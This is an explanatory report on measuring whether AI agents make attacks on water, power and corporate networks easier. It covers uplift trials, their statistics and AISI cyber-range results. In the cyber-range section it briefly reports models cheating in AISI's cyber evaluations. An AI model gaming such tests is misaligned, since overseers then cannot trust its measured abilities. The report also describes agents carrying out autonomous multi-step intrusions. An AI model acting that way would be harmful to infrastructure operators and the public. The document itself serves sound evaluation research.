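# Judging whether general-purpose AI agents make attacks on infrastructure easier

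## What it means for an AI agent to lower a barrier

General-purpose AI agents can read technical manuals, write software and navigate computer networks. These abilities can help engineers run water, power and industrial systems, but could also help a saboteur shut them down. Researchers, AI companies and governments therefore try to judge whether a given agent makes sabotage easier than it already was, and their judgement helps determine who may use the agent.

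An engineer planning an upgrade to a pumping station might ask an agent to list the machines on the station's control network, work out what each one does and flag the weak points. Someone who wants to stop the pumps might send the same request, word for word. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme to give vetted security workers fuller use of the company's models, gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could precede a repair or a break-in. Work on the equipment itself can look equally similar. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, points out that an engineer and an attacker may both use legitimate tools to load new instructions into a machine controller. The two cases differ in timing, authorisation, sequence and context.

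Knowledge and tools are *dual use* when they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that defensive and offensive security work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. The company's rules for Daybreak, its programme of approved access for security work, therefore treat dual-use activity as abuse when the user has malicious intent or lacks authorisation. However, users can falsely claim good intent and authorisation in their requests.

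### Agents, uplift and baselines

An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent adapts as it goes because the outcomes of its steps are uncertain, and lists creating files, acting on websites and delegating to other agents as examples of such steps. A chatbot can explain how to read a network diagram, but the person still has to obtain the diagram, run the software and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent can take over some of that work. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) uses the phrase "attack compression technology" for this reason, and argues that agents cut the time, skill and cost of moving through the phases of an attack.

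*Uplift* is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI model than without it. The *baseline* is what the same person or group could do with the tools already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts open documents, search engines and ordinary software among those tools, so information that users could have found through a web search does not count as uplift. Researchers often express uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it.

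The same model, given the same request, can provide different amounts of uplift because people have different baselines, meaning what they could do without it. An experienced control engineer already understands a pumping station, so an agent may save her an afternoon of work. A newcomer may go from knowing nothing about the station to having a usable map of its network. Baselines also change as the available tools improve, so marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose, changes too.

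AI companies have written the idea into their safety policies, sometimes loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's threshold for offensive hacking, which a model meets if it gives "material uplift", beyond publicly available research or tools, to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. The threshold specifies the baseline and the kind of user but doesn't specify how much uplift is material, and the reviewers marked the policy down for this.

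### Operational technology and the attack chain

*Operational technology*, or OT, refers to the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, whereas office IT stores and moves information. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic mechanism of OT as a loop. At a pumping station, a sensor might measure the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to a pump or valve. This changes the water level, and the sensor measures it again. These loops run continuously, and each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

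The controller is often a small computer called an *industrial controller*, or programmable logic controller (PLC), which reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors. In a water system that covers a wide area, controllers at many sites send readings to a control centre, where operators watch them and can send back new set points.

A fault in OT, unlike one in a payroll system, can damage machinery or injure people, so NIST makes safety the overriding concern and usually ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality. Ghanem describes a controller that has run a packaging line for fifteen years and restarts once a year, during a planned outage. Aggressive network scanning can destabilise devices like that.

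OT was once isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but operators have since connected much of it to business networks and adopted standard computers and operating systems. An agent's general skill with software therefore now applies to some of the systems in a plant. But an agent that can operate the computer controlling a pump may not know what the pump is for or what will happen downstream if it stops.

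Security specialists describe an intrusion as an *attack chain*, the sequence of stages an attacker must complete to reach a goal. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

1. reconnaissance, or studying the target;
2. weaponisation, or preparing the means of attack;
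3. delivery of those means to the target;
4. exploitation of a weakness;
5. installation of a lasting foothold;
6. command and control, or directing the foothold from outside;
7. actions on objectives, meaning whatever the attacker came to do.

For a thief of documents the last stage is copying files. For a saboteur at a pumping station it contains most of the engineering.

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the chain to look for bottlenecks, the stages at which attackers have trouble advancing and defenders have their best chance to stop them. An agent that removes a bottleneck could matter a great deal even if it were mediocre at everything else, whereas one that only makes an easy stage easier may change very little.

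### The barriers, and which of them an agent could affect

Rodriguez and colleagues estimate how much time, effort and knowledge an attacker needs for a single stage of the attack chain, and how hard it is to repeat the attack on other targets. An attacker carrying out a whole project faces a longer list of barriers: knowledge, hands-on skill, time, money, equipment, access to the target, and willingness.

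Lack of knowledge is the barrier an agent can most clearly lower. Models can condense manuals and scattered public documents into a description of how a plant probably works. In *SoK*, a review of 226 sources on advanced AI and critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI lowers the barrier of expertise at several stages of an attack. They add that moving successfully from office networks into operational technology (OT) still depends on knowledge of industrial communication protocols, the physical process, its safety constraints and the particular site, and that AI makes this knowledge easier to acquire but not unnecessary. Some important details about a site may never have been written down.

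An agent can do some of the hands-on work that happens on a computer, but it can only coach someone through work with tools and wiring. Using an agent well also takes skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts possible misusers by six attributes and grades their technical skill from plain prompting up to direct alteration of a model's parameters. According to the paper, many of the gravest misuses are beyond naive users and require someone who can probe a model systematically and combine its abilities over time. A saboteur with an agent may need less industrial training but more practice with AI.

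Agents could save attackers time and money by reducing the labour an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues note that specialists can take months to discover a previously unknown software flaw. An agent that did much of the searching would lower labour costs, though the computing also costs money. Ghanem goes further and says that reconnaissance which once took weeks now takes an afternoon. He asserts this in his article's introduction, but the simulation he reports tests a method of defence and does not measure the speed-up.

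Equipment is harder for software to supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that some experts argue novices seeking biological or chemical weapons still face serious obstacles in obtaining equipment and regulated materials. The comparison with cyberattacks is loose, since much of a cyberattack needs little more than a computer and a connection. But someone who wanted to rehearse an attack on a particular controller would need to obtain one or a faithful simulation of it.

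Access to the target can mean a network route or a person in the building. An agent might help find an existing route, but it cannot create a connection to a machine that has none. Thapa and colleagues list access among the things AI-assisted attackers still need.

An AI agent does not give anyone a motive, but it may reduce the number of willing people a project requires. A plan that calls for five specialists needs five people who will agree to it and keep quiet. If an agent does the work of three, two are enough. The model's refusals then replace the reluctance of those three specialists as a possible obstacle. Researchers cannot learn much about this effect from experiments with volunteers, because everyone in them has already agreed to take part.

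### More people, faster work, or something new

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cyber risk from advanced AI, and the differences matter for test design. *Capability uplift* raises people's skills, so more of them can mount sophisticated attacks. *Throughput uplift* lets attackers work faster or on a larger scale. *Novel risks from autonomous systems* come from agents that carry out reconnaissance, deceive staff or conduct intrusions by themselves, perhaps more effectively and less noticeably than people would.

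In the pumping station example, capability uplift means that a newcomer can now make sense of the control network. Throughput uplift means that a practised group can study forty stations in the time it used to take to study one. In the autonomous case, an agent carries on inside a network without direction, adjusting to what it finds. The categories overlap (an agent that surveys forty stations unattended belongs to two of them), but a trial would need to recruit both beginners and experts to detect both capability and throughput uplift.

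Rodriguez and colleagues judged in early 2025 that AI mainly offered attackers speed, scale and throughput. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on tests of a single Google model. Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, writing that AI had mostly accelerated or scaled existing methods of attack. Both conclusions concern models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of AI's early effect on attacks than of its current effect.

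### Capability, uplift and risk

Public argument about AI and infrastructure often conflates capability, uplift and risk. *Capability* is what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. *Uplift* is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, in the simplest case by multiplying them. An agent that maps a control network flawlessly has a capability, but its uplift is close to zero if free software already does the job as well. Even a large uplift barely raises the risk if the people who receive it have no access to any station.

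Even official thresholds mix capability with uplift. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or if it can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first condition describes a capability and the second is closer to uplift, but neither measures how likely an attack is.

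The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of groups that try, times the attempts each group makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. In a hypothetical case where ten groups each try once a year with a 1% chance of success, the expected number is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. An agent that doubles the chance of success raises this to 0.2. If the chance stays at 1%, an agent that lets each group try five times a year raises it to 0.5, and one that brings in ninety more groups raises it to 1. The last figure is probably too high, because the new groups would be less capable than the original ten. If the lack of a network route to the target keeps the chance of success at zero, the expected number is zero in every case.

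*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this arithmetic to a set of attack scenarios, using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts. It divides average risk with AI by average risk without it and calls the result uplift, although the ratio measures a change in risk rather than in what a person can do. With the AI of late 2025, phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets) had the largest increase. For the scenario of an attack on large infrastructure, the stated reason for the estimates was that AI could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits. The ratios are only as reliable as the estimates, but the method requires its users to state which barrier they think has fallen.

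### Four views of what counts as evidence

Researchers disagree about what would show that an agent has lowered a barrier. Some give the same task to people with and without the agent and compare their results. Others test the agent alone, often in a simulated network known as a cyber range, reasoning that a model able to complete an attack chain unaided leaves little for a skilled user to contribute. Researchers who focus on engineering knowledge ask whether the agent can handle the physical process, safety systems and peculiarities of a real site, and they consider success on ordinary computer networks weak evidence that it can. Still others count only what a model adds to existing tools. By that measure, a highly capable agent may change little if people can already download one nearly as good.

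## Comparing people with and without the agent

Most safety tests examine a model by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this is the wrong thing to test, because harm depends on what a user manages to do, not on whether the model ever produces dangerous text. A newcomer given a flawless description of a pumping station's control network may have no idea what to do with it, while another may get all the help they need from forty dull answers, none of which would trigger a content filter.

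The usual methods don't measure how much an agent helps a person carry out an attack. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with standard scoring, are quick and repeatable but involve no user. Expert review involves people only as judges. Google, for example, asked specialists whether its models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, usually ends when the output appears, and the reports rarely compare that output with a baseline.

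Vaccaro and colleagues propose controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in skill, patience and experience only by chance. If one group does much better than chance would explain, access to the model is the likely cause.

### Three conditions

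A trial of this kind needs at least three conditions:

- *people alone*, with the ordinary tools that set the baseline;
- *AI alone*, attempting the same tasks;
- *people with AI*, using the interface that real users would have.

The uplift ratio, U = HAI/H, divides the performance of people with AI (HAI) by the performance of people alone (H). A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything. The *synergy ratio*, S = HAI/max(H, AI), divides the performance of people with AI by the better of people alone and AI alone. A ratio above 1 means the combination beat both, while a ratio below 1 means it did worse than the better of the two did alone.

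Suppose the task is to draw a correct map of a training copy of a station's network, and 10% of newcomers succeed alone while 40% succeed with an agent. U is then 40/10, or 4. If the agent by itself succeeds in 15% of attempts, S is 40/15, or about 2.7, so the newcomers are contributing something the agent lacks. If the agent by itself succeeds in 40% of attempts, S is 1, and the newcomers may only be passing on its work. U is 4 in both cases, but in the second the agent could help anyone able to open an account, however little they knew.

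Both ratios depend on the trial's conditions. Practice with the model, software that gives it tools, more computing time and further training on specialised data could all raise HAI. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify these factors before the trial and vary them where possible.

### Ratios, differences and zero

The ratio makes results from different tasks easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many people succeed. The hypothetical cases below show the ratio, the difference in percentage points, and the number of people each group would need for a reliable trial (calculated in the next part).

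| Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Ratio U | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points | 223 |
| 18% | 90% | 5 | 72 points | 6 |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8 | 8 points | 483 |

Among 100 people, the model in the first row produces eight extra successes and the model in the second produces 72, although U is 5 for both. The difference alone can also mislead, because it makes the first and third rows look alike. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, calls for both measures for yes-or-no outcomes. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of trials report both. The protocol also warns that relative measures can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare. That warning applies here because success at sabotage should be rare among newcomers.

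The ratio U also has a ceiling, because no more than 100% of people can succeed. If more than 20% succeed unaided, U cannot reach 5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a review when U passes a set value. If that value were 5, a model that raised practised engineers' success rate from 30% to 100% would not trigger a review.

When the outcome is a score instead of a success rate, U depends on where the scale starts. Average marks of 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 give a ratio of 2. If the same judges had used a scale from 0 to 4, the marks would be 1 and 3 and the ratio would be 3.

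If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do what they couldn't do without it, and say that it warrants the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, though, H can be zero by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 2%, a group of 25 people has a 60% chance of producing no successes, and a single success in the group using the model would then raise the flag.

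### How many people a trial needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. They also use the usual 5% significance level, which accepts a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

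n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and z₁ and z₂ are fixed values for the chosen significance level and power. For a two-sided 5% level and 95% power, they are 1.960 and 1.645, and the square of their sum is about 13.0. With success rates of 2% and 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.09 = 0.1096 and the squared difference is 0.0064. This gives n = 222.5, which rounds up to 223 people per group. The formula uses a normal approximation, and a slightly different version in *Statistical primer* gives 227.

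The two human conditions therefore need 446 people in total. Detecting a rise from 18% to 90% would take only about six people per group, although the approximation is unreliable for groups that small. The required sample size depends mainly on the absolute difference, which is why Naqvi and colleagues warn against planning a trial around a relative one.

Published trials have been much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, most of them biological. Four do not report how many people took part. Of the other five, those that compared separate groups had at most 25 people in each group. A trial of that size would miss a rise from 2% to 10% at least three-quarters of the time.

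Researchers disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed effect is the more serious error. Naqvi and colleagues explain that the usual combination of a 5% significance level and 80% power treats a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want to reverse that priority, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. But their own error rates, 5% for each mistake, treat the two as equally serious.

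*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends that researchers claim a new effect only if the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large when the model has no effect, is below 0.005. It recommends this stricter threshold because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Under that rule, the groups in the worked example grow from 223 to about 340. The threshold makes sense for scientific claims that other researchers will build on, but less so as a condition for adding safeguards before a release, because waiting for near-certainty could mean releasing a dangerous model in the meantime.

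### When a trial finds no significant effect

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations, six of which found no significant effect. A non-significant result can mean that the model adds nothing important, or that the trial was too small or its results too variable to detect what the model adds. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reading such results as evidence of safety a fundamental misinterpretation.

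*Equivalence testing* can distinguish a negligible effect from an inconclusive result. Before the trial, researchers set upper and lower bounds on the effects they would consider too small to matter. They then test separately whether the data rule out an effect above the upper bound and an effect below the lower bound. If the data rule out both, they can conclude that any effect is negligible. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, falls entirely between the bounds.

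Suppose researchers decide that an increase of less than eight percentage points in the success rate is negligible. In a trial with 25 people per group, one person succeeds without the agent (4%) and two succeed with it (8%). The difference is four points, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +15, so the researchers can't rule out an effect almost twice their eight-point threshold. If groups of 1,000 produced the same percentages, the interval would run from about 2 to 6 points. The researchers could then say that the agent helps, but by less than eight points.

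The upper bound matters most for a release decision, since it hardly matters for safety whether an agent makes would-be saboteurs less effective. Tomek and colleagues offer no universal rule for choosing this bound, because the right value depends on the consequences of acting on the result. An upper bound of eight points might be acceptable for a task that delays a maintenance report but reckless for one that represents cutting off a city's water.

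### Proxy tasks

Researchers can't ask volunteers to sabotage a working pumping station, so they use *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks that represent the harmful ones. They must then show that performance on the proxy tasks predicts performance on the harmful ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues outline a way to test how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on another. Researchers describe each task with 18 numbers covering the reasoning, knowledge and resources it requires and the risks it carries. They use a formula to calculate a similarity score for any two tasks from these numbers. They then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether the predictions are more accurate when the tasks are more similar.

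The proposal is unfinished, as the paper acknowledges. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. In the appendix's worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but the values used to calculate that figure are assumed for illustration. With the same values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance.

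Even better numbers would not let researchers validate proxies directly for the most harmful tasks, because nobody can measure uplift on those tasks. Researchers have to validate proxies against other safe tasks and assume that the relationship holds for dangerous ones. This is less of a problem for cyber trials than for biological ones, because a simulated network can closely resemble a real one without endangering anyone.

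Even so, people who run these trials worry about realism. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. One, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, said that making the lab environments realistic was a big challenge, and asked who would care about the uplift if they weren't. Another said that a trial has to restrict participants to a few routes towards the goal, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

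### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A trial with hundreds of participants can take months, and developers may release several models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of new models from benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to obtain. They would use a regression, U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is uplift, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much U changes with that score. For cyber uplift, the benchmarks might cover general programming and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Developers would then run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

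This method still relies on benchmarks, which leave people out, but human trials would determine how much weight each benchmark gets. Very few such trials exist. The nine evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' list yield nine values of U, from several different tasks, and none concerns cybersecurity. These data could not support a credible equation. A new model may also differ from earlier ones in the way that matters, for instance because it can carry out steps that users of the older models had to perform themselves.

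### Fixing the criteria in advance

People can disagree about whether a trial's result is alarming, even if the trial was large and well run. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) try to settle that disagreement beforehand in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but their method could also apply to attacks on infrastructure.

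The framework requires researchers to define who may take part, what kind of attack the trial covers and what counts as material uplift. Participants had to have a minimum level of education but not exceed a maximum. In chemistry, for example, they needed at least one college-level course but no degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues reason that people below the minimum could not act on a model's advice and that people above the maximum are already capable. A water-system trial with the same maximum would measure whether newcomers gain skill, but not whether the agent lets practised attackers do more in the same time.

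The researchers divided 527 participants into three groups. The first wrote a plan using only internet search, the second wrote one with the model's help, and the third wrote one without the model and revised it with the model on another day. The researchers could therefore estimate *generative uplift*, how much a model helps people create a plan, separately from *revisionist uplift*, how much it helps them improve one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing whether participants had used the model.

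Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for calling an improvement material. On at least one measure of plan quality, the improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the significance level when researchers test many measures at once, and it had to cover at least 10% of the scoring scale. It had to meet both conditions for creating plans and for revising them, so a model that was excellent at revising plans but useless for creating them would not count as providing material uplift. Because strict corrections can hide real risks, Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient ones and ask researchers to report uncorrected results as well.

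Specialists rated some of the model-assisted work as expert-level in all four domains, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, but only the radiological domain met the criterion for material uplift. A test of the quality of the model's instructions alone would have flagged all four, so the result supports Vaccaro and colleagues' case for measuring people's performance. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

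The design has gaps. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the measured gain from revision includes whatever people would have achieved with a second day's work. The study did not test the model alone. Participants sent the model some 28,000 prompts, which is different from handing a task to an agent. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect specialists' judgement of what would have worked.

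### Slow trials and moving targets

Critics object that human trials cannot keep up with the technology. Paskov and colleagues report that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion. The model can change in the meantime. The practitioner on the cybersecurity trial noticed that the publicly available model had begun refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a trial. They could also release new models to some users first and compare them with the rest, as one interviewee proposed, though this would measure ordinary use better than misuse.

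People also improve with practice, so someone who fails with an agent today might succeed in six months. One interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use a released model a few years later. A release decision depends on that later skill, particularly for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

Unlike control patients in a drug trial, who usually can't obtain the drug, volunteers in the control group can easily open a chatbot if they have an internet connection. If a fifth of the control group used one in the example of 2% and 10%, the group's success rate would rise to 3.6% and U would fall from 5 to 2.8. Researchers can supply restricted laptops, monitor use or offer an amnesty afterwards to anyone who admits to cheating.

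It is also hard to hide from people whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect their performance. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents helped people reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers more quickly. All five participants were co-authors, which makes that problem worse, although the team published detailed logs of the sessions for others to check.

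Because of these problems, some researchers want trials to answer different questions. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten people. They would rather learn how different people interact with AI and how uplift comes about than search for an optimal sample size. A trial like this could show, for example, that newcomers accept an agent's mistaken map of a network while engineers correct it, and that finding might still apply to later models. But a trial like this could not establish that a model's uplift is below a threshold.

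### Volunteers and determined attackers

Trials use students, professionals and other volunteers, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers. A saboteur may persist for months at a task that a volunteer might give up after an afternoon. Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours on the first day and told the specialists grading the plans not to mark down brief ones if participants could probably have filled in the details with more time.

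Results from volunteers probably understate what a determined person could achieve with an agent. But determination also helps people who work without one, so H rises along with HAI and the ratio U could move either way. Someone prepared to spend three months reading manuals may need the agent less than a volunteer with six hours does. Trials with several time limits and some trained participants would show which way U moves, but they would need more groups and more people.

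### When the agent does everything

As agents improve, the person using one may contribute little. Suppose 2% of newcomers succeed alone, the agent alone succeeds in 60% of attempts, and newcomers with the agent also succeed 60% of the time. U is then 30, which is alarming, and S is 1. Researchers could have predicted most of this result without recruiting anyone for the third condition.

The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* calls the difference between a person with AI and AI alone the "cyborg gap". It notes that tasks AI can finish alone reveal little about what people add, and that software developers increasingly decline to work without AI, so new human baselines are hard to get. The post recommends comparing people using the current model with people using the next one. This is easier to arrange, but it measures progress between models rather than uplift over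 ordinary tools.

Human trials are still useful when an agent can complete the proxy task, because the proxy may omit parts of a project that need a person. Mapping a simulated network does not test whether someone can reach the real one or recognise that a drawing of the plant is out of date. Researchers could add such steps and see whether people and agents fail at different points. For work done entirely on a computer, testing the agent alone is cheaper and faster, and researchers can repeat the test with each new model.

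## Testing what the agent can do alone

The strongest argument for testing agents by themselves is that if an agent can take over a network after a one-sentence request, the person making the request needs no hacking skill. Anyone with the same agent and set-up can hand over the whole task, so they should succeed at least as often as the agent does alone, unless they interfere. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies similar reasoning to the company's highest cybersecurity rating, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

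An agent that fails alone may still make attacks easier. It may save a skilled person weeks of work, and that person may be able to get it past the one obstacle that stopped it. Even when an agent succeeds, the testers have done part of the work. They choose the target, install the agent's tools, connect it to the network and usually switch off its safeguards, all of which a newcomer would have to arrange.

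### How a cyber range works

Testers build a cyber range, which is a network of simulated computers, accounts and services. They put the agent on a machine that can reach this network and give it a goal. The agent tries something, reads the result and decides what to try next, until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, has published the longest series of results from such ranges. AISI describes its early ranges as networks in which experts arranged a chain of weaknesses for an attacker who already has some access. These ranges are harder than capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained puzzles where a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden data. A model that is good at these puzzles can still lose track of a long operation.

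AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely. Testers average the number of steps an agent finishes over several runs and count how many runs reach the end. They also have to check how the agent completed the steps, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The attack's 32 steps are not equally hard. In the best run that AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes, the agent completed 22 of them (69%). AISI estimated that those 22 would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). An agent's average number of completed steps can therefore make it look closer to a takeover than it is.

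### Token budgets and cost

Agents read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that are usually a little shorter than a word. The token budget limits how many tokens an agent may use in one attempt. AISI has mostly reported results at budgets of 10 million and 100 million.

AISI found that the number of steps rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

The constants a and b depend on the model, and b is the number of extra steps it completes when the budget grows tenfold. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 9.8 steps with the smaller budget and 16 with the larger one, so its b is about 6. If the pattern continued, it would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens.

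A larger budget requires money but no technical skill from the person running the agent. *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, The Decoder's account of a later AISI comparison, puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The expected cost of one success is the price of a run divided by the success rate, so if an $85 run works 30% of the time, each success costs about $283.

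Testers who set a low token budget can mistake an agent's running out of tokens for a lack of ability. AISI and the security company Irregular argue in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a low cap also makes progress look slower than it is.

Large token budgets make testing expensive. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* ran each of 107 tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of almost 27 billion tokens. The researchers found that as few as 20 runs, cut off at one million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But new models also solved new tasks in ways that were hard to predict, and a release decision may depend on those tasks.

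### The Last Ones

AISI ran seven models on the range, the oldest from August 2024 and the newest from February 2026, and none reached the end. Over those eighteen months, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8, and each generation did better than the one before it on the same budget.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

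| Model | Token budget | Average steps, of 32 | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

The first version's average of 22 steps includes three runs that covered all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A skilled attacker might have been able to take over where those seven stopped, which is one reason to report steps as well as completions.

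Ten attempts per version are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 about 37% of the time. The results are much stronger evidence that some version of the model can finish the range than that the second version is twice as reliable as the first.

An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable agent. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success, and at 60% the chance is 99%. However, failed attempts on a real network can alert the people who run it, whereas AISI starts each run afresh.

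AISI's paper on the first seven models estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Its April post on Mythos Preview raised the estimate to 20 hours without explaining why. AISI may have revised its view of the later steps or assumed a less experienced expert, but either explanation is a guess. If the best early run still counts as six hours of work, it covered 43% of the job by the first estimate and 30% by the second. Counts of steps and completions don't depend on either estimate, so they are a safer basis for comparing models.

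The Last Ones was also an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

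The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate Windows directory systems, which control accounts and permissions for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. The defences include a workstation used only for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors the computers for malicious activity.

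In The Last Ones, the designers included a route through the network, so they knew one existed. They included none in Zero Energy, so an agent had to find weaknesses that a team of specialists had tried to eliminate, which is closer to what a real attacker faces.

The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details or internet access. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

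| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
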